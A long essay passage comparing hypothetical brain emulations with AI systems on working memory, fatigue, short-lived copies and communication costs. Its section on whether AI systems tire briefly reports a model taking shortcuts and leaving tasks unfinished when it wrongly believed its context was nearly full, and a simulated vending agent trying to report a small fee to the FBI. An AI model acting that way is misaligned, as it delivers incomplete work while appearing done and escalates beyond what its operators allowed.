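One explanation for the limit is that memories decay within seconds unless refreshed, so a person can hold only as many as they can refresh in time. If so, engineers might raise the limit by making the relevant neural activity fade more slowly. But people can remember a list of words for ten seconds or more without losing any, even when another task keeps them from rehearsing it. The limit on visual objects also appears immediately, before memories have had time to fade. Oberauer and colleagues conclude that decay cannot explain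 the limit, at least for words. The decay explanation still has defenders, and *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* (2018) combines decay with other causes of forgetting.

Emulations would be better off if everything in working memory shared a fixed supply of some resource, perhaps neural activity, because engineers might be able to add more. Sotala seems to assume something like this in suggesting that spare processors could act as extra working memory. A shared resource would explain why remembering words can interfere with remembering locations, even though the two have little in common. It doesn't easily explain why people remember some letters followed by some digits better than an equally long list of letters, since the two lists should be equally hard if only the supply mattered.

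Interference explains that result better, because similar items disturb one another more. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports two experiments in which people made more errors as word lists grew longer, mostly by giving another word from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but not which belonged where. Oberauer and colleagues favour interference, either alone or together with a small central resource that may hold only one item.

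If they are right, adding storage would not help much. Engineers would have to make the brain's patterns for different items more distinct, which could mean changing how millions of neurons represent everything the person knows. Other explanations of the limit also imply that deep changes would be needed. *Neural Dynamics of Attentional Cross-Modality Control* (2013) describes a network model in which the inhibition needed to recall items in the right order grows exponentially with their number. Earl Miller and Buschman (2015), in *Working Memory Capacity*, suggest that the limit is inherent in how the brain uses rhythmic activity to process information. An engineer could hardly change those rhythms in one place without affecting the rest of the brain.

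A simulation in Soni and Frank's *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) suggests more directly what might happen if engineers simply added storage. It models the circuits that connect the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help select actions. The model received up to four coloured bars at different angles, one after another, and then had to reproduce the colour of the bar at a given angle. It had to learn through reward where to store each colour and which store to read.

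In Soni and Frank's model of working memory, a version with eight stores that could not chunk, or merge similar colours, recalled no more colours precisely than a version with two stores that could. With eight stores, the model had trouble learning which choice had earned a reward, and it often read from two or three stores at once and gave a blend of their contents. The prefrontal cortex has far more groups of neurons than the number of items a person can hold in mind, so Soni and Frank infer that the human limit may come from the difficulty of managing memory.

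Their network began with random connections, whereas an adult emulation would already know how to use its existing working memory. That knowledge might make extra stores easier to learn to use, or it might interfere. Either way, engineers should expect to retrain the emulation after adding the stores, which would require update rules that work.

They might not want to prevent forgetting altogether. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* (2024) points out that a mind with limited capacity has to discard information that no longer matters in order to concentrate on what does.

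### One thought at a time

The other limit shows up when people try to make two simple decisions at once. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key to show whether a tone was high or low, and then names a letter that appears on a screen. If the letter appears a second after the tone, the person names it at normal speed. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, they name it a few hundred milliseconds late, although their eyes and voice are free. This delay is the psychological refractory period. The brain seems to finish choosing one response before it starts choosing the next.

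Zheng and Meister argue that people also think about only one thing at a time when no movement is involved. Even chess grandmasters examine promising moves one by one, though examining them all at once would give them a huge advantage under time pressure. At a party, people follow one conversation and lose the others, though their ears pick up all of them.

A shortage of neurons does not seem to be why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. A realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, and the prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fly brains. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest brains steered animals towards food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it needed to make only one decision at a time, and human thought may have inherited this limit. They admit that this doesn't explain which feature of the brain's circuits imposes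 the limit, and that nobody has made a convincing proposal. Engineers who wanted an emulation to think two thoughts at once would therefore not know what to change.

The operators of an emulation could run two or more copies to follow several trains of thought at once. Thirty emulated grandmasters could each examine one possible move and score it, and another could pick the move with the highest score. Chess programs already examine millions of positions a second, so nobody would pay for this, but a company could compare 30 suppliers the same way. This works because each copy can do its part without knowing what the others are thinking. A problem whose parts all affect one another is much harder to divide.

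### What speed changes

A faster emulation finishes its single train of thought sooner, but it has to stop and look things up just as many times. Suppose finding a clause in its notes takes ten subjective seconds. At a speedup of N = 5, that is two clock seconds, but the thinking between lookups also takes a fifth of the time. If a person would spend a third of the job searching through notes, so would the emulation.

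Running faster can make it harder for an emulation to follow information that arrives from outside. At 1,000 times human speed, a client's one-second pause mid-sentence lasts nearly 17 subjective minutes, and the emulation may forget how the sentence began. Its operators would have to record the client and play the recording at the emulation's speed.

### Checking a contract of 200 clauses

Suppose a company wants to know whether any clauses in a contract conflict. The contract has 200 clauses of 100 words each, so reading it once at 238 words a minute takes 84 minutes. But any two clauses could conflict, and there are 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs to check.

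An emulation could check every pair by keeping a few clauses in mind while it read the rest, then moving on to the next few and skipping the pairs it had already compared. If it keeps k clauses in mind out of n, the number of times it has to read a clause is about

n²/(2k) + n/2.

An emulation with room for four chunks uses one for the clause it is reading, so k is 3. The job then takes about 6,800 clause readings, or 47 hours. If engineers could double the emulation's working memory to eight chunks, k would be 7 and the job would take 21 hours. With this method, the change would save about $53 per contract at $2 an hour and more than $200,000 at $8,000 an hour.

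A sensible lawyer would instead read the contract once, write a line about each clause, and use those notes to decide which clauses to compare. If each note takes a minute and the notes lead to 600 comparisons of a minute each, the job takes about 15 hours. Working this way saves the emulation two-thirds of the time without any change to its brain, but it will miss any conflict that the notes don't point to.

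Sixty-seven copies could finish sooner, in about an hour and a half, if each memorised three clauses and read the whole contract against them. This would take more hours in total than having one emulation check every pair, because most pairs would be checked by two copies.

Some conflicts involve three clauses, any two of which are compatible. Clause 4 might define "services" to include training, clause 90 might make all services free in the first year, and clause 150 might entitle the customer to unlimited training. If a different copy has memorised each clause, each copy may read the other two an hour apart and never connect them. To ensure that some copy has two of the three in mind when it reads the third, the owner could divide the contract into two halves of 100 clauses each. Any three clauses must include two from the same half, so it is enough that every pair within a half is memorised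 by at least one copy. There are 9,900 such pairs, and a copy that memorises three clauses from the same half covers three pairs, so the owner would need about 3,300 copies.

| Method | Subjective hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $8,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation checking every pair | 47 | $95 | $380,000 |
| One emulation with notes | 15 | $30 | $120,000 |
| 67 copies, three clauses each | 94 | $190 | $750,000 |
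| Enough copies to cover every group of three | 4,600 | $9,200 | $37 million |

Notes help the emulation find related clauses, but it still has to understand how they work together. Oberauer and colleagues give reasons to think that the limit on working memory also applies to information in plain view. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. Accuracy fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and people did no better than chance with five factors. A lawyer with five clauses that all modify one another would have to work out what some of them meant together, write that down, and treat the result as one clause. This often works, but the lawyer may leave out an important detail.

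A language model would have the whole contract in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The contract is about 27,000 tokens long, and several commercial models accepted a million by early 2026. In the standard design, the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the one it is processing, so it can compare any two clauses without looking anything up.

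At the prices Binder uses, the model could read the contract and write 20,000 tokens of reasoning for less than a dollar. The company could also run it 200 times, checking one clause against all the others each time, for less than $60. An emulation with notes would cost a similar amount on a single cheap chip. If hardware were that cheap, emulations would be affordable for this job despite their small working memory, and the company would care more about whether the model or the emulation found more conflicts than about cost.

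### How well AI uses a long text

A model that accepts a million tokens may still overlook something in 30,000. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model must find a fact hidden in a long text to answer a question that shares no key words with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long, slightly longer than the contract. Lawyers often face this problem, because a clause about floods and strikes may excuse a late delivery without mentioning deliveries.

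Old information can also interfere with recall of new information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a long list in which the values of 46 labels kept changing, as a patient's blood pressure does in a hospital record, then asked for the latest value of each label. Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of updates multiplied, and most wrong answers were values that later ones had replaced. Accuracy still fell when the total length of the text was held constant, and telling the models to ignore the old values barely helped.

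Larger models did much better. With 400 updates per label, the largest was still fairly accurate, while accuracy had fallen to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models. The length of a model's context window made no significant difference. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also treats this as a limit on working memory, separate from context length, and proposes a remedy modelled on how sleep consolidates memories.

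Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier experiments on people, whose recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference. They attribute this leveling off to people's ability to detach old values from a label before learning new ones. But nobody could keep 46 changing values in mind unaided, so an emulation would need notes to attempt the task. An AI system that can run code could write a short program that overwrote each old value, and would then make no mistakes. Few contracts have anything like 400 amendments to the same term, and with only three updates, the medium-sized and large models were perfect.

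Newer models also seem to be much better at telling similar passages apart. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results on a test in which a model must find the answer to one of eight similar requests hidden in up to a million tokens of text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released about four months earlier. Opus's larger size may explain part of the gain, as Wang and Sun's results would suggest. Still, the gain is so large that failures in 2025 are weak evidence about what AI would miss in late 2026, let alone when emulations might exist. A high score on this test doesn't show that a model could check the contract reliably, because finding a passage is easier than noticing that three passages conflict.

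### What the limit costs in real work

People who can hold more in mind tend to do better at complex mental tasks, according to *Précis of Characterizing the limits of visual working memory* (2019). But this correlation doesn't show how much a lawyer's work would improve if they could hold eight chunks in mind and nothing else about them changed. The dissertation summarised in the précis also examines whether people with high scores have more capacity or use it more consistently. Starting each job from an alert snapshot of the emulation might recover much of the loss if low scores come mainly from lapses of attention, but not if they come from a lack of capacity.

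As with learning from examples, tests on living people could provide better evidence. Researchers could plant conflicts involving two to six clauses in realistic contracts. They would give the contracts to current AI systems and to experienced lawyers, with and without notes and search software. They would then record how many conflicts each lawyer or system found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

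Comparing the lawyers' results with and without notes would show how much ordinary tools can compensate for a small working memory. If lawyers with tools found five-clause conflicts nearly as often as two-clause ones, the limit would slow their work somewhat but barely reduce its quality. If they missed most conflicts involving four or five clauses and AI systems did not, an employer would have a strong reason to use AI for such contracts, even if emulations cost no more to run.

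## Sleep, fatigue and motivation

Shulman guessed that copying a rested emulation could multiply output severalfold, and he cited three studies of how people's performance varies as support. The studies show that tiredness harms performance, but most of the saving would come from the owner no longer having to pay for hardware while a worker slept.

### How much worse tired people work

One of Shulman's three studies is a 2003 laboratory experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues on 48 healthy adults. For 14 nights, some spent eight hours in bed, some six and some four, while another group went without sleep for three nights. People on six or four hours got steadily worse at every task. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* reports that after two weeks, the six-hour sleepers had as many lapses of attention as people who had missed one whole night, and the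 four-hour sleepers as many as people who had missed two. Yet after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. An owner choosing which moment of an emulation to save should therefore go by its test scores, not by how rested it feels.

These results come from comparing tired people with rested ones, but the owner would be comparing a rested copy with a worker who sleeps properly every night. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, people who spent eight hours in bed performed at a largely stable level for the next 16 hours. Only the short sleepers became less vigilant, slower and gloomier, and by then they had been awake for 21 hours. If office work follows the same pattern, a rested person's best hour is not much better than their average waking hour.

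The study of doctors that Shulman cites appears to show a larger effect. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 American doctors in their first year of hospital training. The doctors reported a significant error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months without any shift of 24 hours or more, and in 16% of months with five or more such shifts. But the doctors themselves judged whether tiredness had caused the error, and they worked 43% more hours a week in the months with five or more long shifts, which gave them more chances to make one. Errors that they did not blame on tiredness rose much less. A randomised trial that Barger and colleagues cite is better evidence. Serious errors were 36% more frequent on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on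 one that kept shifts under 16 hours, a difference that matters a great deal to patients but is far from severalfold.

Short breaks seem to matter even less. Henning, Jacques and colleagues (1997), in *Frequent short rest breaks from computer work*, prompted computer operators at two sites to take four extra breaks an hour. The 73 operators at the larger site got no more done, but the 19 at the smaller site did when the breaks included stretching, which also made their eyes, legs and feet more comfortable. An emulation need not feel such discomfort, so even that gain might not apply. Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge (2016), in *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance*, combined 11 results covering 705 people. Breaks took up 9.3% of working time, yet people did slightly more work (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly better work (by 0.23). An owner who used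 fresh copies instead of giving emulations these breaks would probably save little more than the time the breaks take.

Long workdays are a bigger problem. A 2011 review cited in *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* found that accident risk is twice as high after about 12 hours of work as after 8. Hanson's continuing ems work about 12 hours a day, so other workers might have to redo some of their evening work. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* reports that lost sleep harms alertness and attention more than working memory. A tired emulated lawyer might still understand how several clauses fit together but overlook another relevant clause.

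One good night's sleep may not be enough to prepare an emulation for a snapshot. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights, then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer they slept on the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and do mental tasks quickly, but their vigilance and mood did not follow the same pattern. An owner could give the emulation a fortnight's holiday before taking the snapshot, since the cost would be spread over thousands of copies.

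### Tracing Hanson's 0.1% a minute

Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and that rest restores about 1% per minute. He infers that people need to spend roughly a tenth of the workday on breaks, taken not much more than an hour or two apart. He therefore expects many spurs to last about an hour.

He cites two works for these rates. *Momentary work recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg 2009) discusses in general terms how breaks restore psychological resources. The numbers come from the other, a 2012 paper in which Amin Alvanchi and colleagues looked for better working hours for construction workers. Alvanchi explains how he arrived at them in his doctoral thesis, *Incorporating the Effects of Complex Dynamic Interactions in the Construction Decision Making* (2011).

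The 0.1% is his interpretation of an experiment in *Mental effort causes vigilance decrease due to resource depletion* (Smit et al., 2004). Participants worked continuously for 50 minutes on tasks that required sustained attention. Performance fell on the demanding task but not significantly on the easy ones, so the figure applies only to demanding work that requires sustained attention.

Alvanchi did not measure the 1% recovery rate but derived it from a 1973 study's rule that mental work requires rest equal to a tenth of the time worked. He reasoned that if one minute of rest has to undo ten minutes of work, people must recover ten times as fast as they tire. Hanson then divides one rate by the other and gets back the original tenth. Hanson's conclusion about breaks may well be right, but the two rates are not independent evidence for it.

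Even taken at face value, the rates imply a small gain from fresh copies. Performance would fall by 6% over an hour, averaging 97% of full speed. A worker who then rested for six minutes would do 58.2 minutes of full-speed work in 66 minutes, or 88%. Replacing that worker every hour with a fresh copy would raise output by about 10%. Choosing the best time of day might add a little more. In Alvanchi's model of a steel workshop, productivity ranges from 73% at 3 a.m. to 107% at 10 a.m., though he based that range partly on interviews with the managers. Together the two gains come to less than 20%, so the rest of Hanson's factor of two or three has to come from sleep and leisure.

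### What a spur saves

A continuing emulation that works productively for 8 of every 24 subjective hours spends a third of its hardware time on productive work. At 12 hours, it spends half. Its owner cannot switch the hardware off while it sleeps, because the emulation benefits from sleep only if the computer simulates its sleeping brain.

A rested copy that runs for one hour on a job it already understands can spend nearly all of that hour on useful work. If it needs 15 minutes of briefing, 75% of the hour is useful, which is one and a half times the 12-hour worker's share. A 30-minute briefing eliminates the gain over the 12-hour worker, and a 40-minute briefing eliminates the gain over the 8-hour worker. Fifteen minutes is a short briefing, since at 238 words a minute it is enough to read about 3,600 words once, with no time to think about them.

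The owner can reduce this problem by running spurs for longer. Suppose a spur lasts L minutes, spends b of them on briefing and loses a fraction r of its performance per minute. Its useful share is about

1 − b/L − rL/2,

which is highest when

L = √(2b/r).

With Hanson's r of 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Briefing | Useful share of a one-hour spur | Best length | Useful share at that length |
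|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 89% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 72% | 2 hours 53 minutes | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 4 hours 5 minutes | 76% |
| 60 minutes | none | 5 hours 46 minutes | 65% |

These lengths are rough because they are extrapolated from a 50-minute measurement to several hours. But if fatigue builds up anywhere near this slowly, most spurs should last an afternoon rather than an hour, and even an hour of briefing would not cancel out the saving.

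The owner can limit the learning lost with each spur by keeping one emulation permanently in the job as a trainee and copying new spurs from it every few weeks. Suppose a firm needs ten hours of useful work in every subjective hour, around the clock. It could run twenty emulations that each work 12 hours a day, or the trainee plus about thirteen spurs that each do useful work 75% of the time. The trainee adds little to the cost. This method works well if all the jobs are alike, but badly if each worker looks after different clients, because the trainee learns only about the clients it deals with.

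Briefing also widens the cost gap between emulations and AI. A memo from a spur on a single cheap chip costs $6, or $8 if the spur spends a quarter of its time being briefed, while a language model writes one for less than a dollar.

### Dividing long work into short turns

Many jobs take weeks, and someone has to divide them into pieces small enough for a spur. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested how well people can do this because it hoped to build trustworthy AI out of many small pieces of human-like thinking. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each passing notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*).

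One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of combined work, the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. Even at 90 minutes each, a lone programmer would have solved 32 in that time. Goldhaber and Evans warn against a direct comparison, because the players were new to the method and spread thinly over the problems. Fifteen of the puzzles never had more than five players, so some probably went unsolved only because nobody continued them.

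One player recalled cases where reading the problem and the previous attempts took the whole ten minutes. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code was never fixed because nobody had time to find it. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Copies of one emulation would probably do better than strangers. They would understand each other's shorthand and agree on how to set out a problem, and an hour is six times as long as these turns. The same player compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break. Even returning to one's own project is slow when the notes are poor. Copies of one programmer would also tend to overlook the same mistakes.

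Ought also tried dividing up judgement, in a later experiment where people assessed arguments about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, and neither the review nor the other steps. Ought (2020) found that combining their verdicts made it possible to distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, while people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which would be a serious weakness in a long chain of reasoning.

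AI agents have since completed a much larger job in short sessions. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the core of the Linux operating system. The work took almost 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. Each session began with no memory of the others, so the agents relied on notes, shared code and a large set of automatic tests. Tests like these might have caught the mistake that 41 people missed. Emulated programmers could use the same method, but a barrister planning a defence has no program that can check each hour's work.

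Unlike Ought's players, an emulation's owner can save the emulation after an hour's work and start the next copy from there, so the new copy needs no briefing. But the snapshot preserves tiredness as well as ideas, and after a few such hours the copies are as tired as any other worker would be. To keep the ideas and lose the tiredness, the emulation must sleep, leave notes for a fresh copy, or have its fatigue edited out.

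### Whether an emulation would need to sleep

Sleep seems to serve several functions, and an emulation would need only some of them. One proposed function is clearing waste from the brain. In 2013, Maiken Nedergaard's team reported that fluid carries waste out of mouse brains faster during sleep than during waking, though a 2024 mouse experiment at Imperial College London found the opposite. An emulation would not need this function in either case, because its simulated neurons would produce no waste.

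Sleep also strengthens memories. People who sleep after studying tend to remember more, and sleeping rats replay the patterns of brain activity from mazes they ran earlier. A spur that will end within hours doesn't need this, but a trainee does. A trainee that used the brain's update rules but never slept might retain surprisingly little from a year of hard work.

Learning during the day strengthens connections between neurons overall. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that sleep also serves to weaken them again, so that the brain has room to keep learning. Their team measured thousands of connections in mice and found them about 18% smaller after sleep, except for the largest fifth, which hardly changed. If Tononi and Cirelli are right, engineers could try to replace a night's sleep with a quick calculation that shrinks an emulation's connections directly. The engineers would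 have to know which connections to spare, since shrinking them all equally might weaken the memories the emulation most needs.

Until somebody works that out, the owner could run the emulation faster while it sleeps. Like speeding up its holidays, this would save no money if hardware cost rises in proportion to speed.

Some people need less sleep than others. In 2009, Ying-Hui Fu and colleagues described two relatives with a rare mutation in the gene DEC2 who slept about 6.25 hours a night, compared with about 8 for family members without it. An emulation of such a person could work 13.75 hours a day instead of 12, a gain of 15%. People also differ in how much sleep loss impairs them, and *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) presents evidence that these differences are stable traits. An owner choosing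 whom to scan could test for both. Short sleepers are evidence that the need for sleep is adjustable, but they don't show that engineers could remove it, since nobody has found a person who stays healthy with no sleep.

Caffeine works mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the waking brain and makes people sleepy. If an emulation included adenosine, engineers could imitate this effect by holding it at its morning level. The emulation would feel more alert, but it would still miss whatever sleep does for its memories and neural connections.

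Stimulants are less useful to people who are already rested. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations of items, but they chose the combinations less well and were no more likely to find the best answer. An owner who already starts every job from a snapshot of a rested emulation would probably gain nothing by simulating the effects of these drugs.

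### Why thinking is tiring

Researchers disagree about what mental fatigue is, and the answer affects whether an emulation would have it. On one account, hard thinking changes the brain's chemistry. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had people do either demanding or easy versions of the same tasks for more than six hours, and scanned their brains several times during the day. The demanding-task group ended up with more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control. They also became more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

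If a chemical build-up like this causes fatigue, an emulation would tire only if its makers had modelled the chemical. They could also reset the chemical to its morning level between tasks without changing the connections that store the day's learning.

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued instead that the feeling of effort is the brain's estimate of what else it could be doing with the same attention. On this account, a student finds an essay exhausting partly because there is a phone on the desk. A 2015 experiment by Jesper Hopstaken and colleagues fits this well. People got worse at a memory task over about two hours, but their performance recovered considerably when the experimenters told them that doing well would let them leave sooner. That is hard to explain if they had simply run out of some mental resource.

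Any emulation that weighed its options as people do would have this fatigue signal, however crude its simulated chemistry, and its owner could not remove the signal by resetting a single number. But the owner could change the options. A virtual office without messages, windows or colleagues might make the work less tiring, though perhaps also unbearable. A spur's reaction is hard to guess. Work might feel easy because the spur has nothing else to do with its hour, or it might feel like a bad way to spend its last hour.

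Smit and colleagues compared similar explanations on a smaller scale. They added irrelevant events to a dull task, which should have helped people stay alert if monotony were the problem, but it did not. Both accounts could be partly true if chemical changes provide some of the information the brain uses for its estimate. Researchers could learn more by offering people a large bonus after six hours of hard work, when glutamate has built up. If performance recovered fully while glutamate stayed high, resetting glutamate would probably do little for an emulation.

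### Boredom, pay and refusal

Resetting deals with boredom better than with most problems of motivation. Each copy starts with no memory of the invoices that earlier copies processed, and it is reset before burnout, which takes months, can develop. But the most skilled snapshot comes from somebody who has done the job for years and may already be bored with it, so the owner may have to accept less experience to get more enthusiasm.

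Pay is harder to arrange, because a spur has no time to spend it. The owner could instead pay the emulation the spur was copied from, as long as the spur cares about that emulation's future. Shulman points out that even selfish emulations would have a reason to encourage such loyalty, because an emulation about to be copied cares equally about both copies and would want each to care about the other. Hanson expects competition to favour workaholics, who need less persuading to work. He thinks slavery would be possible but would bring owners little profit, since free emulations would already work for barely more than the cost of their hardware.

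Some copies may still refuse to work, or object to being ended. Scattered refusals would cost very little. If one spur in ten refused five minutes into an hour's work, the owner would lose less than 1% of the hardware time and could start another. But identical copies given the same briefing will tend to react alike, so an owner is more likely to see no refusals for months and then have nearly every copy refuse on the same morning, perhaps because of something in the news. Copies that quietly did bad work would cost more than copies that openly refused, because the owner would pay for the whole hour and might not notice.

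An owner can test briefings in advance on a few hundred copies, none of which would remember the earlier attempts, and keep the wording that gets the most co-operation. This would probably work, and it is a form of manipulation that no living employee has ever had to resist. Hanson adds that ems would sometimes be unable to tell a simulated test from reality, which he expects to make them especially loyal in unusual situations. He also expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide. That right would let a continuing worker leave for good, but it would not protect the person's other copies from being asked to do the same job.

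Some people work hard because they think the work matters, and an employer that wants emulations for their judgement would presumably want such people. They might also be the most troubled to learn that they were the four-thousandth copy to spend the same hour on the same file. The employer could avoid telling them, but would then be relying on the judgement of workers it had deceived.

### Whether AI systems get tired

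AI agents do not sleep, and the length of time they can work has grown quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025. A year later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's at more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

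They still fail more often on longer tasks, which could look like fatigue. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simpler pattern roughly fitted METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T),

where T is its time horizon. With a horizon of ten hours, it would complete 93% of one-hour tasks but only 25% of twenty-hour ones. Yet it would be no more likely to go wrong in the last hour than in the first. A tired person is different, because the risk rises as the day goes on.

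Some AI systems get worse as they work. In a 2025 study, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a plan and all the necessary facts, so they only had to carry out many simple steps. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier ones were in their input. Larger models were affected too, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect.

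Other failures look more like poor motivation. In 2025, the software company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of context window, often with plenty left. Cognition fixed this by giving the model a much larger window and letting it use only part of it. Andon Labs had models run a vending-machine business in a simulation spanning months. Every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or became stuck on something irrelevant, and one tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide with full context windows. Newer models are steadier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a later version of the test.

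AI operators can deal with most of these problems by starting a fresh session from notes, just as an emulation's owner would start a fresh spur. In both cases, starting fresh removes useful knowledge along with the mistakes, but rereading notes costs an AI far less than it costs an emulation.

Developers also have more control over an AI's willingness to work. Language models refuse some requests, and since 2025 Anthropic has let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. But developers train both the willingness and the refusals, and can change either in the next version, though not always precisely. An emulation starts out willing to do only what the original person would do.

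### Testing a spur without an emulation

Living people could imitate a spur fairly well. An expert would work on a real case for an hour, write notes, and set the case aside for several months, returning once they had forgotten most of it. Researchers would record how long the expert needed to catch up and compare the finished work with similar cases done in one stretch. This would improve on Ought's relay because the same person would write and read the notes.

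The catching-up time would show whether spurs are worth using. If it were about five minutes, useful work from a spur would cost a little over half as much as work from the 12-hour worker. If it were an hour, spurs would have to last most of a day and would save about a quarter of the cost. Where the expert never properly caught up, the owner would have to keep a continuing emulation and pay to run it through the night.

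The researchers should give the same cases to AI agents, running some in one long session and restarting others from notes. They should also repeat the comparison on jobs that take weeks, for which there is the least evidence. If agents became unreliable after a month however often their operators restarted them, an emulation that sleeps every night and still remembers the whole case could compete for this work.

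## Communication and how much speed-up is useful

When copies of an emulation share a job, they have to tell one another what they find, and running them faster helps less if they must wait for the rest of the world. People and teams of AI agents already have both problems, so there is evidence about how useful copying and speed-up can be.

### What copies could tell each other

In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared how fast people convey information in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the bits of information per syllable, which is higher when the next syllable is harder to guess. The languages ranged from 5 bits per syllable, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely syllables, to 8 bits, a choice among 256. But people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the rate is nearly the same across the languages,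 about 39 bits a second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a statement from the French national research organisation CNRS.

Measured by words instead of sounds, speech carries only about 13 bits a second, so someone who took in 10 bits a second through an eight-hour day would need more than six hours to tell a colleague all of it. People summarise instead, and have to guess what the colleague will need. Emulations would have to do the same at any speed, because two emulations at N = 5 would talk five times as fast by the clock but would also have five times as much to report.

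An author can write a message once, but every reader still has to read it. If each copy in a team writes a 300-word report every hour and reads everyone else's at 238 words a minute, reading takes nine minutes of each hour in a team of eight, 39 minutes in a team of 32, and almost the whole hour in a team of 48. A language model could read the same 47 reports for less than 60 cents, even at $30 per million tokens.

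Copies of one person should need fewer words to communicate than strangers do. Sotala describes words as symbols that listeners map onto their own concepts, so misunderstandings arise when two people's concepts differ. Two new copies have identical concepts, and each knows exactly what the other knew when they separated, so they only have to tell each other what has happened since.

That advantage shrinks as the copies gain separate experience, and they may not notice. In a 2011 experiment by Kenneth Savitsky and colleagues, people overestimated how well they had conveyed the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, and did so more with their spouses than with strangers. A copy that had spent a month on one client's affairs might make the same mistake with a copy that had never heard of the client.

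Hanson suggests that ems could also read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. This should be easiest between recent copies, whose brains correspond neuron for neuron. It might show one copy what another was picturing, which would help when describing a design or a face. It might not pass on what the other had learned last month, because most of that is stored in the connections between neurons rather than in their current activity.

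### Joining two minds

A more ambitious proposal is to connect emulations so thoroughly that each can use the other's memories. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give the example of an economist and a physicist. Only someone who knew both subjects deeply might see a connection between them. The two could find it by explaining their work to each other, but only if one of them first suspected that this was worth the time. A joined mind could notice the connection without that prior suspicion.

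Sotala and Valpola base their proposal for joining two brains on the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves. When surgeons cut it, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind, with its own knowledge and attention. The proposal is to do the reverse, which Sotala and Valpola guess would take at least millions of links. For living people, that is far more than the 96 electrodes in the 2006 implant they cite. Between two emulations on the same computer, adding a link would mean changing the software, much like adding one within a single emulated brain.

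The harder part is getting each brain to understand the other's signals. Sotala and Valpola assume that most of the cortex runs variations of one learning algorithm, so an area can learn to interpret whatever signals reach it. They cite experiments on young animals in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed visual representations. They also assume that the cortex can move memories between areas, as it seems to do when storing long-term memories, and that scientists already understand the basis of attention fairly well.

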